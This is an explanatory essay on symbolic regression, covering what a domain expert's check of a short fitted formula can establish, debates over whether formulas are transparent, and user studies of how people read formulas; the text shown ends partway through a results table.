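# Checking a short formula by hand: what a domain expert's judgement of a symbolic model can and cannot establish

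## Formulas as models, and the claims made for them

Symbolic regression is a family of machine-learning methods that search for a mathematical formula to fit data. Most machine-learning models consist of thousands or billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read. Researchers call a formula interpretable because it may fit on one line, where a domain expert (someone who knows the subject the formula describes, though not necessarily machine learning) can read and judge it. What that judgement can establish depends on what people claim for the formula, and these claims vary considerably in strength.

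### Expressions, trees and size

A closed-form expression, or formula for short, is a finite combination of variables, constants, arithmetic operations and standard functions such as exp, log and sin. Software usually stores it as an expression tree. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for equation-finding programs, uses the example (x + y) × z. The multiplication is at the root, and its two branches are the variable z and an addition with x and y beneath it. A computer evaluates the tree from the bottom up, so with x = 2, y = 3 and z = 4, it first adds x and y to get 5, then multiplies by z to get 20.

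The size of a formula is the number of nodes in its tree. This one has three variables and two operations, so its size is 5. Constants also count, so 3.2 + x has size 3, and the straight line a + bx has size 5.

Size is only a rough guide to how hard a formula is to read. PySR, a widely used program described in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023), measures size by counting every node equally unless the user changes the weights. Users may have reason to do so, because a dilogarithm, a special function, looks commonplace to a particle physicist and very odd to someone who studies fluids. De Franca, Virgolin and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science*, an analysis of a 2022 competition between programs, point out that f(g(h(x))) has four nodes and f(x) + h(x) × g(x) has eight, yet the second can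 be easier to reason about.

### How the search works

In ordinary regression, the analyst picks the form of the model, such as a straight line, and the computer finds the constants. In symbolic regression, the computer searches for the form as well. Scientists have long searched for formulas by hand. Kepler looked for patterns in Tycho Brahe's observations and found that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its orbital radius. Cranmer notes that Planck's radiation law began as an expression fitted to measurements.

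Most programs rely on genetic programming, which imitates natural selection. PySR starts with 40 populations of 1,000 small random formulas. It draws a handful from one population, usually picks the one with the best score, and makes an altered copy. A mutation changes part of the formula's tree, such as turning a plus sign into a multiplication sign, while a crossover swaps branches between two trees. The copy then replaces the oldest formula in the population. After many such steps, the program simplifies the algebra and tunes the constants with a standard numerical optimiser. It simplifies only occasionally because a useless formula can be an intermediate step towards a good one. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero, but one more mutation can turn it into x·x − x·y.

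There are other ways to search. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, describes a program that generates every possible formula up to a size of about 10, beyond which the search takes too much computing. Gao, Yi and Sun (2026), in *MorphingNet*, train a neural network whose units are formulas, then rewrite the result in a shorter form.

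Whatever the search method, a bigger formula can nearly always fit the data more closely. Desmond's extreme example is a polynomial of degree N − 1, which can pass exactly through N data points but will probably be useless anywhere else. Programs therefore track both error and size, and discard a formula if another is at least as good on both counts and better on one. The remaining formulas make up the Pareto front, which contains the most accurate formula found at each size, except where a smaller formula is at least as accurate.

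Someone has to choose a formula from the front, because the front does not determine how much accuracy an extra node must add to be worth including. Desmond warns that the usual ways of choosing have no rigorous justification and can radically alter the outcome. Desmond's remedy is to score formulas by description length, the information needed to state a formula together with the errors it leaves. *EvoMO-SR* (2026), which uses a large language model to drive the search, lists three common rules: take the simplest formula, the most accurate one, or the one at the "knee" of the front, where making the formula larger begins to improve accuracy only a little.

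Choosing a formula can involve judgement as well as a rule. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026) ran PySR 25 times on data about colliding atomic nuclei. It weighed accuracy against size and required the formula to behave well over the whole relevant domain. If candidates were still tied, it chose the one whose plotted surface looked most like that of a neural network trained on the same problem. An expert may therefore be checking a formula that someone already chose partly because it looked right.

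### R²

The usual measure of accuracy is R², the share of the variance in the target that a model accounts for. Aldeia (2025), in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, gives the standard definition:

R² = 1 − Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is an observed value, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for it and ȳ is the mean of the observed values. Suppose the observed values are 1, 2 and 3 and the predictions are 1.1, 2 and 2.9. The squared errors add up to 0.02, the squared distances from the mean add up to 2, and R² is 0.99. R² is 1 for a perfect fit, 0 for a model that always predicts the mean, and negative for a model that does worse than that.

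Good programs now reach very high R² values. On 130 benchmark problems with known true formulas, Gao and colleagues report an R² above 0.999 for 96 to 97% of problems at the three lower noise levels and for 70% at the highest. But R² measures fit to a particular set of data, so the claims it can support depend on where those data came from.

### Five claims

The weakest claim anyone can make for a formula is that it reproduces the data used to fit it. A high R² on those data is enough to establish this. Desmond's polynomial passes this test perfectly, which shows how easy the test is to pass.

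A more useful formula also predicts new cases in the same range. Analysts usually test this by setting aside a random part of the data before fitting, then computing R² on that part. Such prediction is enough for some purposes. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* (Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) describes emulators, quick formulas that replace slow simulations. An emulator only needs to match the simulation over the settings people will use, whether or not it resembles a law of physics.

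Another claim is that the formula **predicts outside the range** of the data, which is called extrapolation. Kahlmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with Newton's law of cooling, T(t) = T_env + (T₀ − T_env)e^(−kt), in which an object at temperature T₀ cools towards the temperature of its surroundings, T_env, at rate k. They fitted a polynomial to the first 35 minutes of cooling. It matched that period closely but then predicted that the object would become colder than the room. A formula found by PySR extrapolated better, but symbolic form doesn't guarantee good extrapolation. In the 2022 competition, de Franca and colleagues generated data from a smooth step plus a small sine wave, gave the programs inputs between −15 and 15, and tested the results on inputs from 15 to 40. R² was often negative, even at the lowest noise level, and no program found the sine wave.

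An even stronger claim is that this **is the formula that generated the data**. Researchers can check this directly only with synthetic data, where they wrote the generating formula themselves. Even then, they need a rule for what counts as the same formula. Kahlmeyer and colleagues accept a candidate if it differs from the original only by a constant offset or a constant factor. In the competition, for example, one generating formula was 0.4x₁x₂ − 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ + 1, and a program called Bingo returned 0.4(x₁ + 6.25)(x₂ − 3.75) + 10.37. Multiplying out Bingo's formula gives the original, except that the final constant is 0.995 instead of 1.

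A formula can predict accurately without being the one that generated the data. Most programs in that competition exceeded an R² of 0.9 at all four levels of the rediscovery task, but only four recovered any formula exactly, and only at the two easier levels. Methods have since improved. Gao and colleagues recovered the generating formula for 96 of 104 targets built from functions in their program's library. When the true formula is unknown, *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) treats low error outside the training range as a practical proxy for having found it. This proxy can fail because, as Kahlmeyer and colleagues observe, x² and x² + log x are indistinguishable in slightly noisy data at large x, and the logarithm may be the scientifically interesting part.

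Enough noise can also make it impossible for any method to recover the generating formula from the data alone. *Causal discovery from Bayesian symbolic regression* (Guimerà, Cohrs and colleagues, 2026) describes the noise level above which this happens, where a trivial formula, such as a constant, becomes more probable given the data than the true one. This threshold rises with the number of observations and falls as the true formula becomes more complicated. For real measurements, a short generating formula may not exist. Desmond allows for this by counting a search as successful if it finds the true equation when there is one, and otherwise the best available description.

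The last claim is that the formula **describes what would happen if someone changed a variable**. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, distinguish this from prediction with a medical example. Among patients with heart failure, an earlier hospital stay may help predict death, but that doesn't mean refusing to admit patients would save lives.

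Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Observable-Specific Validity Tests for Scientific AI*, provide a case small enough to work through by hand. A quantity P varies at random with variance 1. Two others depend on it:

Z = P + 0.1 × noise  
Y = 2Z − 3P + 0.1 × noise

The noise terms are independent and also have variance 1. In observational data, Z is almost equal to P, so Y is close to 2Z − 3Z, or −Z. The best straight line through the observations has a slope of about −0.97 and an R² of about 0.91. If an experimenter sets Z directly, P no longer moves with it, and each unit added to Z raises Y by 2. The formula Y = −0.97Z therefore predicts the observations well but gets the direction of the intervention's effect wrong. The formula Y = 2Z − 3P predicts both the observations and the effect of the intervention correctly.

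Guimerà and colleagues set out conditions under which a recovered formula describes the effects of interventions. For example, the measured variables must include the true causes, the noise must be independent across variables and over time, and the system must be stable. An expert has to judge from knowledge of the subject whether many of these conditions hold. Hernán and colleagues stress that no score computed from observational data can measure the accuracy of a causal estimate, however good the data are.

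These claims are only loosely ordered by strength. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, shows that a "wrong" model can predict better than the correct one. Prediction error includes the error from estimating constants with limited data, and a simpler model with fewer constants may reduce that error by more than its wrong form adds. It is also possible to learn what causes what without finding the formula. In a simulated system of two variables, Guimerà and colleagues raised the noise until the generating formula could no longer be recovered, and their method still identified which variable influenced the other.

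### Plausible and correct

A formula is plausible if it is consistent with what the expert already believes about the subject, so two experts with different beliefs can reasonably disagree about whether it is plausible. It is correct if it is true of the thing it describes, for the particular claim someone is making. The same formula can therefore be correct for one claim and incorrect for another, as the polynomial from the cooling example is.

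| Claim | The formula is correct if | The cooling polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the data | its outputs match the data used for fitting | Correct |
| Predicts new cases in the same range | its outputs match fresh readings from the first 35 minutes | Correct |
| Predicts outside the range | its outputs match later readings | Wrong: it falls below room temperature |
| Is the generating formula | it is equivalent to the formula that produced the data | Wrong: the data came from an exponential |
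| Says what a change would do | its outputs match what happens when someone moves the object to a colder room | No answer: it has no variable for the room |

An expert who knows that warm objects cool quickly at first and then more slowly could find the polynomial plausible over those 35 minutes. Conversely, Planck's formula fitted the measurements before quantum mechanics existed to explain it, so agreement with established theory would have been a poor test of it. Bartlett and colleagues warn of expressions that are "mathematically correct but physically meaningless", and they look to domain knowledge to tell a genuine mechanism from a spurious correlation.

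### Who checks formulas, and why

Scientists check formulas hoping to find a law, or at least a dependable summary of behaviour too complicated to derive from first principles. They may need the formula to hold outside the measured range, or to be the one that generated the data. Engineers often want less from a formula. Bartlett and colleagues mention formulas that relate the design of a motor or a chemical reactor to its performance, and formulas compact enough to run on a small control device. For these formulas, good prediction over the operating range may be enough, provided the equipment stays within it.

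In medicine, a model's recommendations may need justification. Aldeia cites US Food and Drug Administration guidance on software that supports clinical decisions, and a scoring formula, derived from health records, that predicts which patients have treatment-resistant hypertension. A clinician who uses such a score to identify patients relies on its predictions for new cases, but one who reads a term in it as something to treat makes a further claim about the effect of intervening. In the 2022 competition, an infectious-disease specialist rated formulas for forecasting COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths by how much she trusted them.

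Auditors of AI models are instead interested in formulas that describe a neural network. Cranmer and colleagues had earlier proposed using symbolic regression to interpret such networks, by fitting a formula to what a trained network computes and then reading the formula. An auditor has to ask about fidelity, meaning how closely the formula matches the network. A formula can describe a network correctly even if the network models the world incorrectly.

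## Whether writing a model out as a formula makes it transparent

Advocates of symbolic regression call formulas transparent because the reader can see the whole model, with no hidden weights. Critics reply that a line of symbols can be as hard to understand as a table of weights. The two sides often disagree about what a person should be able to do with a model before it counts as transparent.

### What a reader can do with a formula

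According to de Franca and colleagues, the main advantage of a formula is that practitioners can inspect, debug and adapt it by hand. A specialist can change a term they distrust or add something known from theory, which may make the model more accurate. A reader can also differentiate the formula to find how fast its output changes with each input.

Schnur and Chawla (2023), in *Information Fusion via Symbolic Regression*, demonstrate these uses on body fat, which normally takes an X-ray scan to measure accurately. They searched for a formula that estimates it from simple body measurements, using data on 2,403 American adults. On people held back from the search, their best formula reached an R² of 0.879, against 0.843 for a linear regression with the same nine inputs available. With the numbers rounded, it has this form:

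Body fat (%) = 43.3 − 10.1 × (2.24 − 0.0131 × waist) × (f + g)

Here f depends on waist, hips and weight, while g depends on waist, height, arm circumference and sex. A reader can plot f and g separately, or calculate an estimate from one person's measurements. Differentiating the formula with respect to waist shows that each extra centimetre adds (0.866 − 0.0053 × waist) percentage points for a woman of average build and (0.882 − 0.0058 × waist) for a man of average build. At a waist of 90 cm, that is about 0.39 points for the woman and 0.36 for the man.

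The derivative also shows that, for the man, the formula predicts less fat for a larger waist beyond about 152 cm, where the derivative reaches zero. The largest waist in the data was 154.9 cm, so this weakness affects very few people and would barely change R², but a reader can still find it by hand.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues more broadly for inherently interpretable models, which include short rule lists as well as formulas. Such a model needs no second model to explain it, so the explanation can't differ from what the model computes. Readers can also see what an interpretable model leaves out, whereas omissions in a proprietary one can go unnoticed. For example, COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves,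 but Rudin suspects that many don't know it.

Rudin also disputes the common belief that a readable model must be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came when the team interpreted the results, found errors and false assumptions in the data, and tried again. But Rudin holds that interpretability depends on the domain, so no one form of model is always interpretable, and a short model is useful only in some domains.

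### Simulatability and decomposability

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency, two of which matter for formulas. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, constant and calculation has a meaning that a person can grasp. The third kind, algorithmic transparency, concerns the method that produced the model, for example whether that method always reaches the same solution.

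Anyone with a calculator can take Newton's law of cooling, T(t) = T_env + (T₀ − T_env)e^(−kt), and in about a minute find the temperature at a given time. Each part of the formula also has a meaning: T_env is the temperature of the room, the bracket is the initial gap between object and room, and the exponential is the fraction of that gap remaining after time t.

Researchers usually claim simulatability for symbolic regression. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes symbolic regression as targeting this property by searching for short expressions, and Schnur and Chawla treat it as simply plugging in values. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) turned both properties into survey questions, asking people for a formula's output and for how it behaves as one variable changes.

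Lipton notes that what counts as a "reasonable" time to work through a model is subjective, though only within the limits of human capacity. Lipton concludes that no type of model is intrinsically interpretable, because a linear model with enough variables can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Decomposability requires individually meaningful inputs, and even then the apparent meaning of a part can be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

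### Form and length

A neural network can be a closed-form expression, as Kacprzyk and van der Schaar point out in *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024). Many networks pass weighted sums of their inputs through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which uses only arithmetic and the exponential function, so they can be written out in full. A network with 10 inputs and one layer of 100 sigmoid units would become a formula of 4,901 nodes, which nobody would call transparent.

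Advocates can answer this example by saying they meant only short formulas, but that makes length the test of transparency, and a neural network can be short too. A single sigmoid unit with one input is the S-shaped logistic curve that biologists use for population growth. Symbolic regression also doesn't guarantee a short formula. Aldeia notes that the models it produces often grow unnecessarily complex.

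A shorter formula is also not always easier to understand. De Franca and colleagues give the example of f(g(h(x))), which is shorter than f(x) + h(x) × g(x) but can be harder to reason about. In the longer formula, each function acts directly on x, so a reader can study them one at a time. In the shorter one, the reader has to follow x through h, then g, then f.

Some researchers have tried to replace node counts with measures that penalise nesting. Under one such measure, from Kommenda and colleagues (2015), e^(sin √x) is nearly 4,000 times as complex as 7x² + 3x + 5. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar doubt that any sensible assumption about readers would lead to that figure. Someone who knows the sine function can see that e^(sin √x) keeps swinging between about 0.37 and 2.72 in ever wider waves, which takes more thought than recognising a parabola, but hardly 4,000 times as much.

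Node counts remain in use partly because they are easy to compute, and Kacprzyk and van der Schaar accept that they often correlate with difficulty. Node counts are good enough for steering a search away from enormous formulas, but an expert can't use them to judge which of two short formulas will be easier to check.

### A simple curve without a simple formula

Restricting the search to short formulas works less well when no short formula describes the data. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar illustrate this with an engineering test in which a machine stretches a metal sample until it breaks. The engineer plots stress (force per unit area) against strain (the stretch as a fraction of the original length). At first the line is straight, and the metal would spring back if released. Beyond the yield strength, the metal deforms permanently. At room temperature, the stress in aluminium keeps rising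 to a maximum, then falls as the sample narrows and breaks.

An engineer can describe this curve in a few sentences. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar ran PySR on the measured curve for an aluminium alloy at 300 °C, where y is stress and x is strain, and report these formulas:

| Size | R² | Formula for the stress y |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.163 | 63.3e^(−x) |
| 5 | 0.529 | 78.8 − 285x |
| 6 | 0.733 | 74.9 cos(7.78x) |
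| 8 | 0.750 | 71.2 cos(x/(x − 0.277)) |
| 10 | 0.770 | 147 cos(8.58x − 0.429) − 71.5 |
| 11 | 0.836 | −428x + 428 cos(0.0711 log x) − 324 |
| 15 | 0.933 | 428 cos(3.31x − 0.0751 log(1.16x)) − 320 |
| 18 | 0.970 | 168 cos((7.23 − cos(e^(−421x)))(x − 2.03)) − 88.1 |

The short formulas are easy to read but clearly wrong. The size-6 formula gives a stress of 74.9 at zero strain, when nothing is stretching the metal. The size-18 formula fits much better, and a patient reader can work out how. The term e^(−421x) drops from 1 almost to 0 within the first 0.01 of strain, which shifts the angle inside the outer cosine and raises the stress from near zero to about 80. The outer cosine then gradually lowers the stress.

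Nothing in aluminium corresponds to either cosine or to the constants 7.23 and 2.03, so the formula is not decomposable, even though it is simulatable, at least with a calculator. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely used survey, follows a common ranking that conflicts with this result, because it treats every simulatable model as decomposable too. The ranking holds only if simulating a model means reasoning about it as a whole, not just calculating its output.

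The example involves one program, one curve and one set of permitted functions. A search that could join separate pieces with if-then rules might have found something closer to the engineer's description. Someone who only needs a quick substitute for the measurements may also not care what the cosines mean. But Kacprzyk and van der Schaar found the same difficulty when predicting the temperature of water from its mass, its initial temperature and the heat energy added to it. They simulated ice warming, melting and boiling into steam. Even at size 40, PySR's formula reached an R² of only 0.867, and it contained cosines inside logarithms inside cosines.

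### Two rules for building a readable model

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar propose a compromise, in which arithmetic joins the variables but some of the functions are curves learned from data, for the reader to look at as graphs. For the water problem, their program found

t = s₁(E/m + s₂(t₀))

with an R² of 0.999, where s₁ and s₂ are the learned curves. On the graph, s₂ is nearly a straight line with a slope of 0.49, close to 0.50, the energy in calories needed to warm a gram of ice by one degree. The curve s₁ rises, runs flat while ice melts, rises again, runs flat while water boils, and rises once more. The widths of the flat parts give 78.85 calories per gram for melting and 540.91 for boiling, against true values of 79.72 and 540.00. This model is decomposable in a way that PySR's formulas were not, although nobody can write it out in ordinary symbols.

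Two rules determine which combinations Kacprzyk and van der Schaar accept as transparent:

1. Any function of one variable is transparent, because a reader can plot it. Applying such a function to a transparent expression gives another transparent expression.
2. Adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two transparent expressions gives a transparent expression, provided they have no variables in common.

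The reasoning behind the second rule is that expressions without shared variables act independently, so a reader can understand each one and then combine the results. A repeated variable prevents this. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar's example is a formula for the frequency ω of light from a moving source:

ω = ω₀ × (1 + v/c) / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here ω₀ is the frequency at rest, v is the speed of the source and c is the speed of light. If v/c lies between −0.6 and 0.6, the top of the fraction lies between 0.4 and 1.6, and the bottom between 0.8 and 1. A reader who treats these ranges as independent would conclude that the fraction lies between 0.4 and 2. Its true range is 0.5 to 2, because the top equals 0.4 only when the bottom equals 0.8. The reader's method, interval arithmetic, gives the exact range when every variable appears once, but may give too wide a range when a variable repeats.

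The remedy is to treat the whole fraction as a single function s of v/c and plot it. The formula becomes ω = s(v/c) × ω₀, in which each variable appears once. The graph shows that s always rises with v/c and grows without limit as the source's speed approaches the speed of light.

Of the 100 physics equations in the Feynman Symbolic Regression Database, a standard benchmark, 86 can be written to satisfy both rules. This suggests that much of physics can be expressed within the rules. It is weaker evidence about formulas that come straight from a search, because physicists have had decades to rearrange textbook equations into convenient forms. As written, Schnur and Chawla's body-fat formula breaks the second rule, since waist size appears three times. When they multiplied it out, they got 24 terms, 13 of which contain waist size.

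Applied to the symbols alone, Kacprzyk and van der Schaar's rules allow f(g(h(x))) but rule out f(x) + h(x) × g(x), because x appears three times. De Franca and colleagues prefer the second expression. The disagreement disappears when a reader plots the expressions, since each has only one variable and can be drawn as a single curve. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar also acknowledge that some curves are hard to interpret even as graphs, and that a long chain of compositions can overload the reader. They derive their rules from the assumption that people understand a complicated expression by breaking it into parts, which only experiments on readers can test.

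### Knowing how something behaves

The rules help readers work out how a formula behaves. In *No Equations Needed* (2025), Kacprzyk and van der Schaar ask whether the formula is necessary. They distinguish a model's syntactic representation, the arrangement of its symbols, from its semantic representation, a description of its behaviour. For a model of logistic growth with a ceiling of 2.8, the syntactic representation is an equation for the rate of growth. The semantic representation describes the model's curves. If a population starts below 1.4, its growth speeds up, then slows as it approaches 2.8. If it starts above 2.8, it shrinks towards that value.

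Experts usually know more about how a quantity behaves than about the form of its equation. A pharmacologist expects the concentration of a drug in the blood never to be negative and to fall to zero eventually, and sets doses by the height and timing of its peak. But they may not know whether the best equation contains a square root. To check a formula against this knowledge, someone must first derive its behaviour, which takes time and mathematical skill and may be impossible if the formula is too complicated.

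This argument also weakens the claim that formulas are easy to edit. Suppose an engineer wants to lower the peak of the size-18 aluminium formula. Changing 168 to 160 reduces it from about 80 to about 72, but also makes the stress at zero strain negative, at about −3.5. The engineer would have to adjust other constants to fix that, and each adjustment could disturb something else. In Newton's law of cooling, by contrast, changing T_env changes the final temperature but not the starting temperature.

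Kacprzyk and van der Schaar's alternative predicts the description of a curve directly. Given a starting value, their program predicts the sequence of shapes, such as "rising and bending upwards", and the points where one shape changes to the next, then draws a curve to match. An expert can edit the description without editing an equation. So far the program handles only a single quantity changing over time.

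Their case assumes that people want an equation mainly to learn how the model behaves. That fits the pharmacologist, but not a physicist who hopes to find the generating formula and cares which terms are in it. A formula can also be analysed exactly. Schnur and Chawla point out that standard calculus can find its roots, turning points and asymptotes without fitting a second model. A reader who can do this mathematics can learn how the model behaves from the same formula that shows its terms.

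### Recognising consequences without calculating

The philosopher of science Henk de Regt proposes a related test in *Understanding Scientific Understanding*. By this test, a theory is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences without exact calculation. De Regt wrote this for whole theories, so applying it to a single fitted formula stretches it a little, but it distinguishes the examples above quite well.

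Newton's law of cooling meets De Regt's criterion for anyone who knows the exponential function. They can see that the object starts at T₀, cools quickly, then slows down and never falls below room temperature. The size-18 formula for aluminium fails, because readers have to do some arithmetic to see even its general shape. The formula for light from a moving source is harder to classify. Many readers would struggle with the fraction but could see the main consequences at once from the graph of s. The criterion allows for this, since it requires a theory to be intelligible in only one of its representations.

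Whether writing a model as a formula makes it transparent also depends on the reader. In de Regt's account, scientists' skills determine which qualities make a theory intelligible to them. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, de Regt and Dieks (2003) add that which theories are intelligible can change over time. So the claim that a formula is interpretable is incomplete without a specified reader.

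A formula can pass the test and still be wrong. De Regt argues in *Scientific understanding* (2015) that the crucial condition for understanding is intelligibility, not truth, which is why scientists can learn from idealised and even fictional models. But an intelligible formula makes some errors easier to catch. A reader who knows that non-constant polynomials never level off can predict, without seeing any later data, that a polynomial fitted to the first 35 minutes of cooling will be wrong about later times.

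A more thorough sceptic would stop using words such as "interpretable" altogether. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan challenges the widespread view that machine learning has a serious "black box problem". Krishnan argues that these words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, which makes them hard to use in solving the problems that prompted the demand for interpretability.

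Lipton agrees that the term is ill-defined but draws the milder conclusion that anyone who calls a model interpretable should choose a definition and show that the model meets it. For a formula, that could mean showing that a named group of readers can calculate its output, state what each constant stands for, or predict how it behaves at extreme inputs. Lipton adds that if trust means only confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy whether or not anyone can read it. People want interpretability when accuracy on test data doesn't capture everything that matters in use. An expert checking a formula therefore needs to know what the test data left out, such as inputs outside the range tested or the effects of an intervention.

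## How well people work out what a formula does

Researchers often assume that people can work out what a short formula does. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025), a critical review, reports that papers on equation-finding often equate interpretability with sparsity, meaning few terms. Since 2012, several groups have tested readers instead of only counting symbols, asking them to copy formulas from memory, calculate their outputs, describe their behaviour, or choose the more readable of two. These tasks make different demands on a reader, and a formula that is hard in one task is not always hard in another.

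### Copying a formula from memory

In *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data*, Icke and Rosenberg (2012) recruited 20 people who held or were studying for graduate degrees, in subjects ranging from physics to accounting. Each participant saw 30 expressions for 10 seconds each. After each one disappeared, they wrote it down from memory and rated how easy it was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 1 (very difficult). The first five expressions only showed participants the range of difficulty, so the analysis covers the other 25.

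The expressions combined up to five variables (t, u, x, y and z) with numbers, arithmetic, powers, square roots, logarithms and exponentials. These are some of the results, with a square counted as one operation and no constant:

| Expression | Size | Correct copies (out of 20) | Median difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(x) | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| e^√(log(t²)) | 5 | 19 | 0.25 |
| 0.2t + uy | 7 | 20 | 0.25 |
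| (t + u + x)(y − z) | 9 | 13 | 0.375 |
| log(x) + log(y) − log(t) − log(x) | 11 | 12 | 0.375 |
| (tx/u) − ((y − z)/x) | 11 | 2 | 0.625 |
| 0.2e^(−2x)/(z + x) − √y/(ux) | 17 | 0 | 0.875 |
| tx + uy + zy + xu + tz | 19 | 2 | 0.637 |

Expression size alone accounted for 79% of the variance in the median ratings. Participants found every expression up to size 7 easy, with median ratings of 0.3 or below, and nobody correctly copied the expressions of size 16 and 17.

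Twelve people could copy one expression of size 11 and only two could copy another of the same size, so size doesn't explain the difference. Icke and Rosenberg fitted a linear model in which difficulty rose with size and with the depth of the expression's tree. For a given size and depth, difficulty fell as the number and average size of "blocks" (parts that a reader can pick out as units) rose. The model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the ratings, though it used five fitted constants to describe only 25 expressions.

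A correct copy doesn't show that the participant understood the expression. A participant could copy all four terms of log(x) + log(y) − log(t) − log(x) without noticing that the first and last cancel, leaving log(y) − log(t), and the task gave no credit for noticing. Icke and Rosenberg intended the ratings to capture understanding, but the ratings closely followed the copying errors (correlation 0.94), so participants may largely have been rating how hard an expression was to remember. Memory matters less for an expert checking a formula, who can keep it in view.

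### Working out outputs and behaviour

*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* reports an online survey that asked people to reason about formulas instead of remembering them. The survey reached 334 respondents through university departments, Reddit and Twitter. Each respondent answered eight questions with four options, giving 2,672 answers. The questions were about 1,000 randomly generated formulas, which could contain arithmetic, powers, square roots, sines and cosines.

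Half the questions asked about a formula's output. One example uses the formula

(5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14)

and asks which number is closest to its output when x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28: −410, −41, 410 or −20.5. The top of the fraction is 41. The bottom is the cosine of 3.14, which is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41. The arithmetic is easy, but the reader has to know the cosine of π.

The other half were about how a formula behaves as one variable changes. One example is 5√sin(x − 3.14) for x between −1 and 1. If we treat 3.14 as π, the sine is positive when x is negative, and the formula stays below 5. When x is positive, the sine is negative and has no real square root, so the function is bounded but not always defined. An expert needs the same kind of reasoning to find inputs for which a formula breaks down.

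Respondents also stated how confident they were in each answer. The researchers grouped answers about formulas with the same structural features, then multiplied the share of correct answers in each group by the average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, if 80% of answers were correct and the average confidence was 0.75, the result would be 0.6, or 60%. After dropping groups with fewer than 10 answers, they had 73 data points, to which they fitted a linear score:

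Score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n_o − 3.4n_nao − 4.5n_naoc

The terms are:

- ℓ, the size of the formula
- n_o, the number of operations of any kind
- n_nao, the number of non-arithmetic operations, such as square roots and sines
- n_naoc, the length of the longest chain of non-arithmetic operations applied directly to one another, counted in links, so that √x has 0 and sin(√x) has 1.

The formula x₁·x₂ + x₃ has size 5 and two operations, both arithmetic. The formula sin(exp(√x)) has size 4 and three operations, all non-arithmetic, in a chain with two links. Their scores are:

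x₁·x₂ + x₃: 79.1 − 0.2 × 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 77.1

sin(exp(√x)): 79.1 − 0.2 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 − 3.4 × 3 − 4.5 × 2 = 57.6

The shorter formula scores about 20 points worse. Counting the three functions in the chain instead of its two links would widen the gap to 24 points. The survey's formulas didn't include exponentials, so using the score here assumes people find them about as hard as sines and square roots.

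The score also supports de Franca and colleagues' view that f(g(h(x))) can be harder to reason about than the longer f(x) + h(x) × g(x). If f, g and h are all non-arithmetic functions, the nested formula scores 57.6 and the longer one 64.8.

The support is weak, however, because the score fits the answers only loosely. Its R² was 0.506 on the data used for fitting and 0.545 in cross-validation, with a mean absolute error of 26%. A 7-point difference between two formulas is therefore not very informative. The researchers also pooled both types of question and all levels of expertise, so the score can't show whether mathematicians and laypeople struggle with the same formulas.

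Even so, the choice of task can matter a lot. Only two of Icke and Rosenberg's 20 participants could copy tx + uy + zy + xu + tz, which scores about 71, while 19 could copy e^√(log(t²)), which scores at most about 57. The sum has many symbols to remember, but evaluating it takes only multiplication and addition. The nested expression is easy to remember, but a reader could easily miss that it is undefined for t between −1 and 1, where the logarithm of t² is negative or doesn't exist. The survey's ranking is probably more relevant to someone who has the formula on paper.

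### Following a calculation step by step

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online, all with at least a high-school education, to complete worksheets that required little mathematical knowledge. They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had fully tried. Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The models used made-up data with variables named a to e and gave a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would be right half the time.

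The logistic regression is itself a short formula. In one version, participants calculated

T = 0.2a − 0.09b − 0.26c − 0.21e + 0.02

and then the output, 1/(1 + 2.7^(−T)), answering "yes" if it was above 0.5. With a = 100, b = 100, c = 10 and e = 10, for instance, T is 6.32 and the output is about 0.998, so the answer is "yes". The worksheet set out each multiplication and addition, and suggested typing the last step into a search engine. A reader who understands the formula can skip that step, because the output is above 0.5 exactly when T is positive. But participants could get the right answer without noticing this.

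Participants then answered a "what if" question about what the model's answer would be if one input changed slightly. For the logistic regression and neural network, they could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes a similar distinction in research on explanations. Forward simulation means predicting an output from an input, and counterfactual simulation means predicting how the output changes when the input does.

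These are the numbers of correct answers out of 930:

| Model | Original input | "What if" question | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
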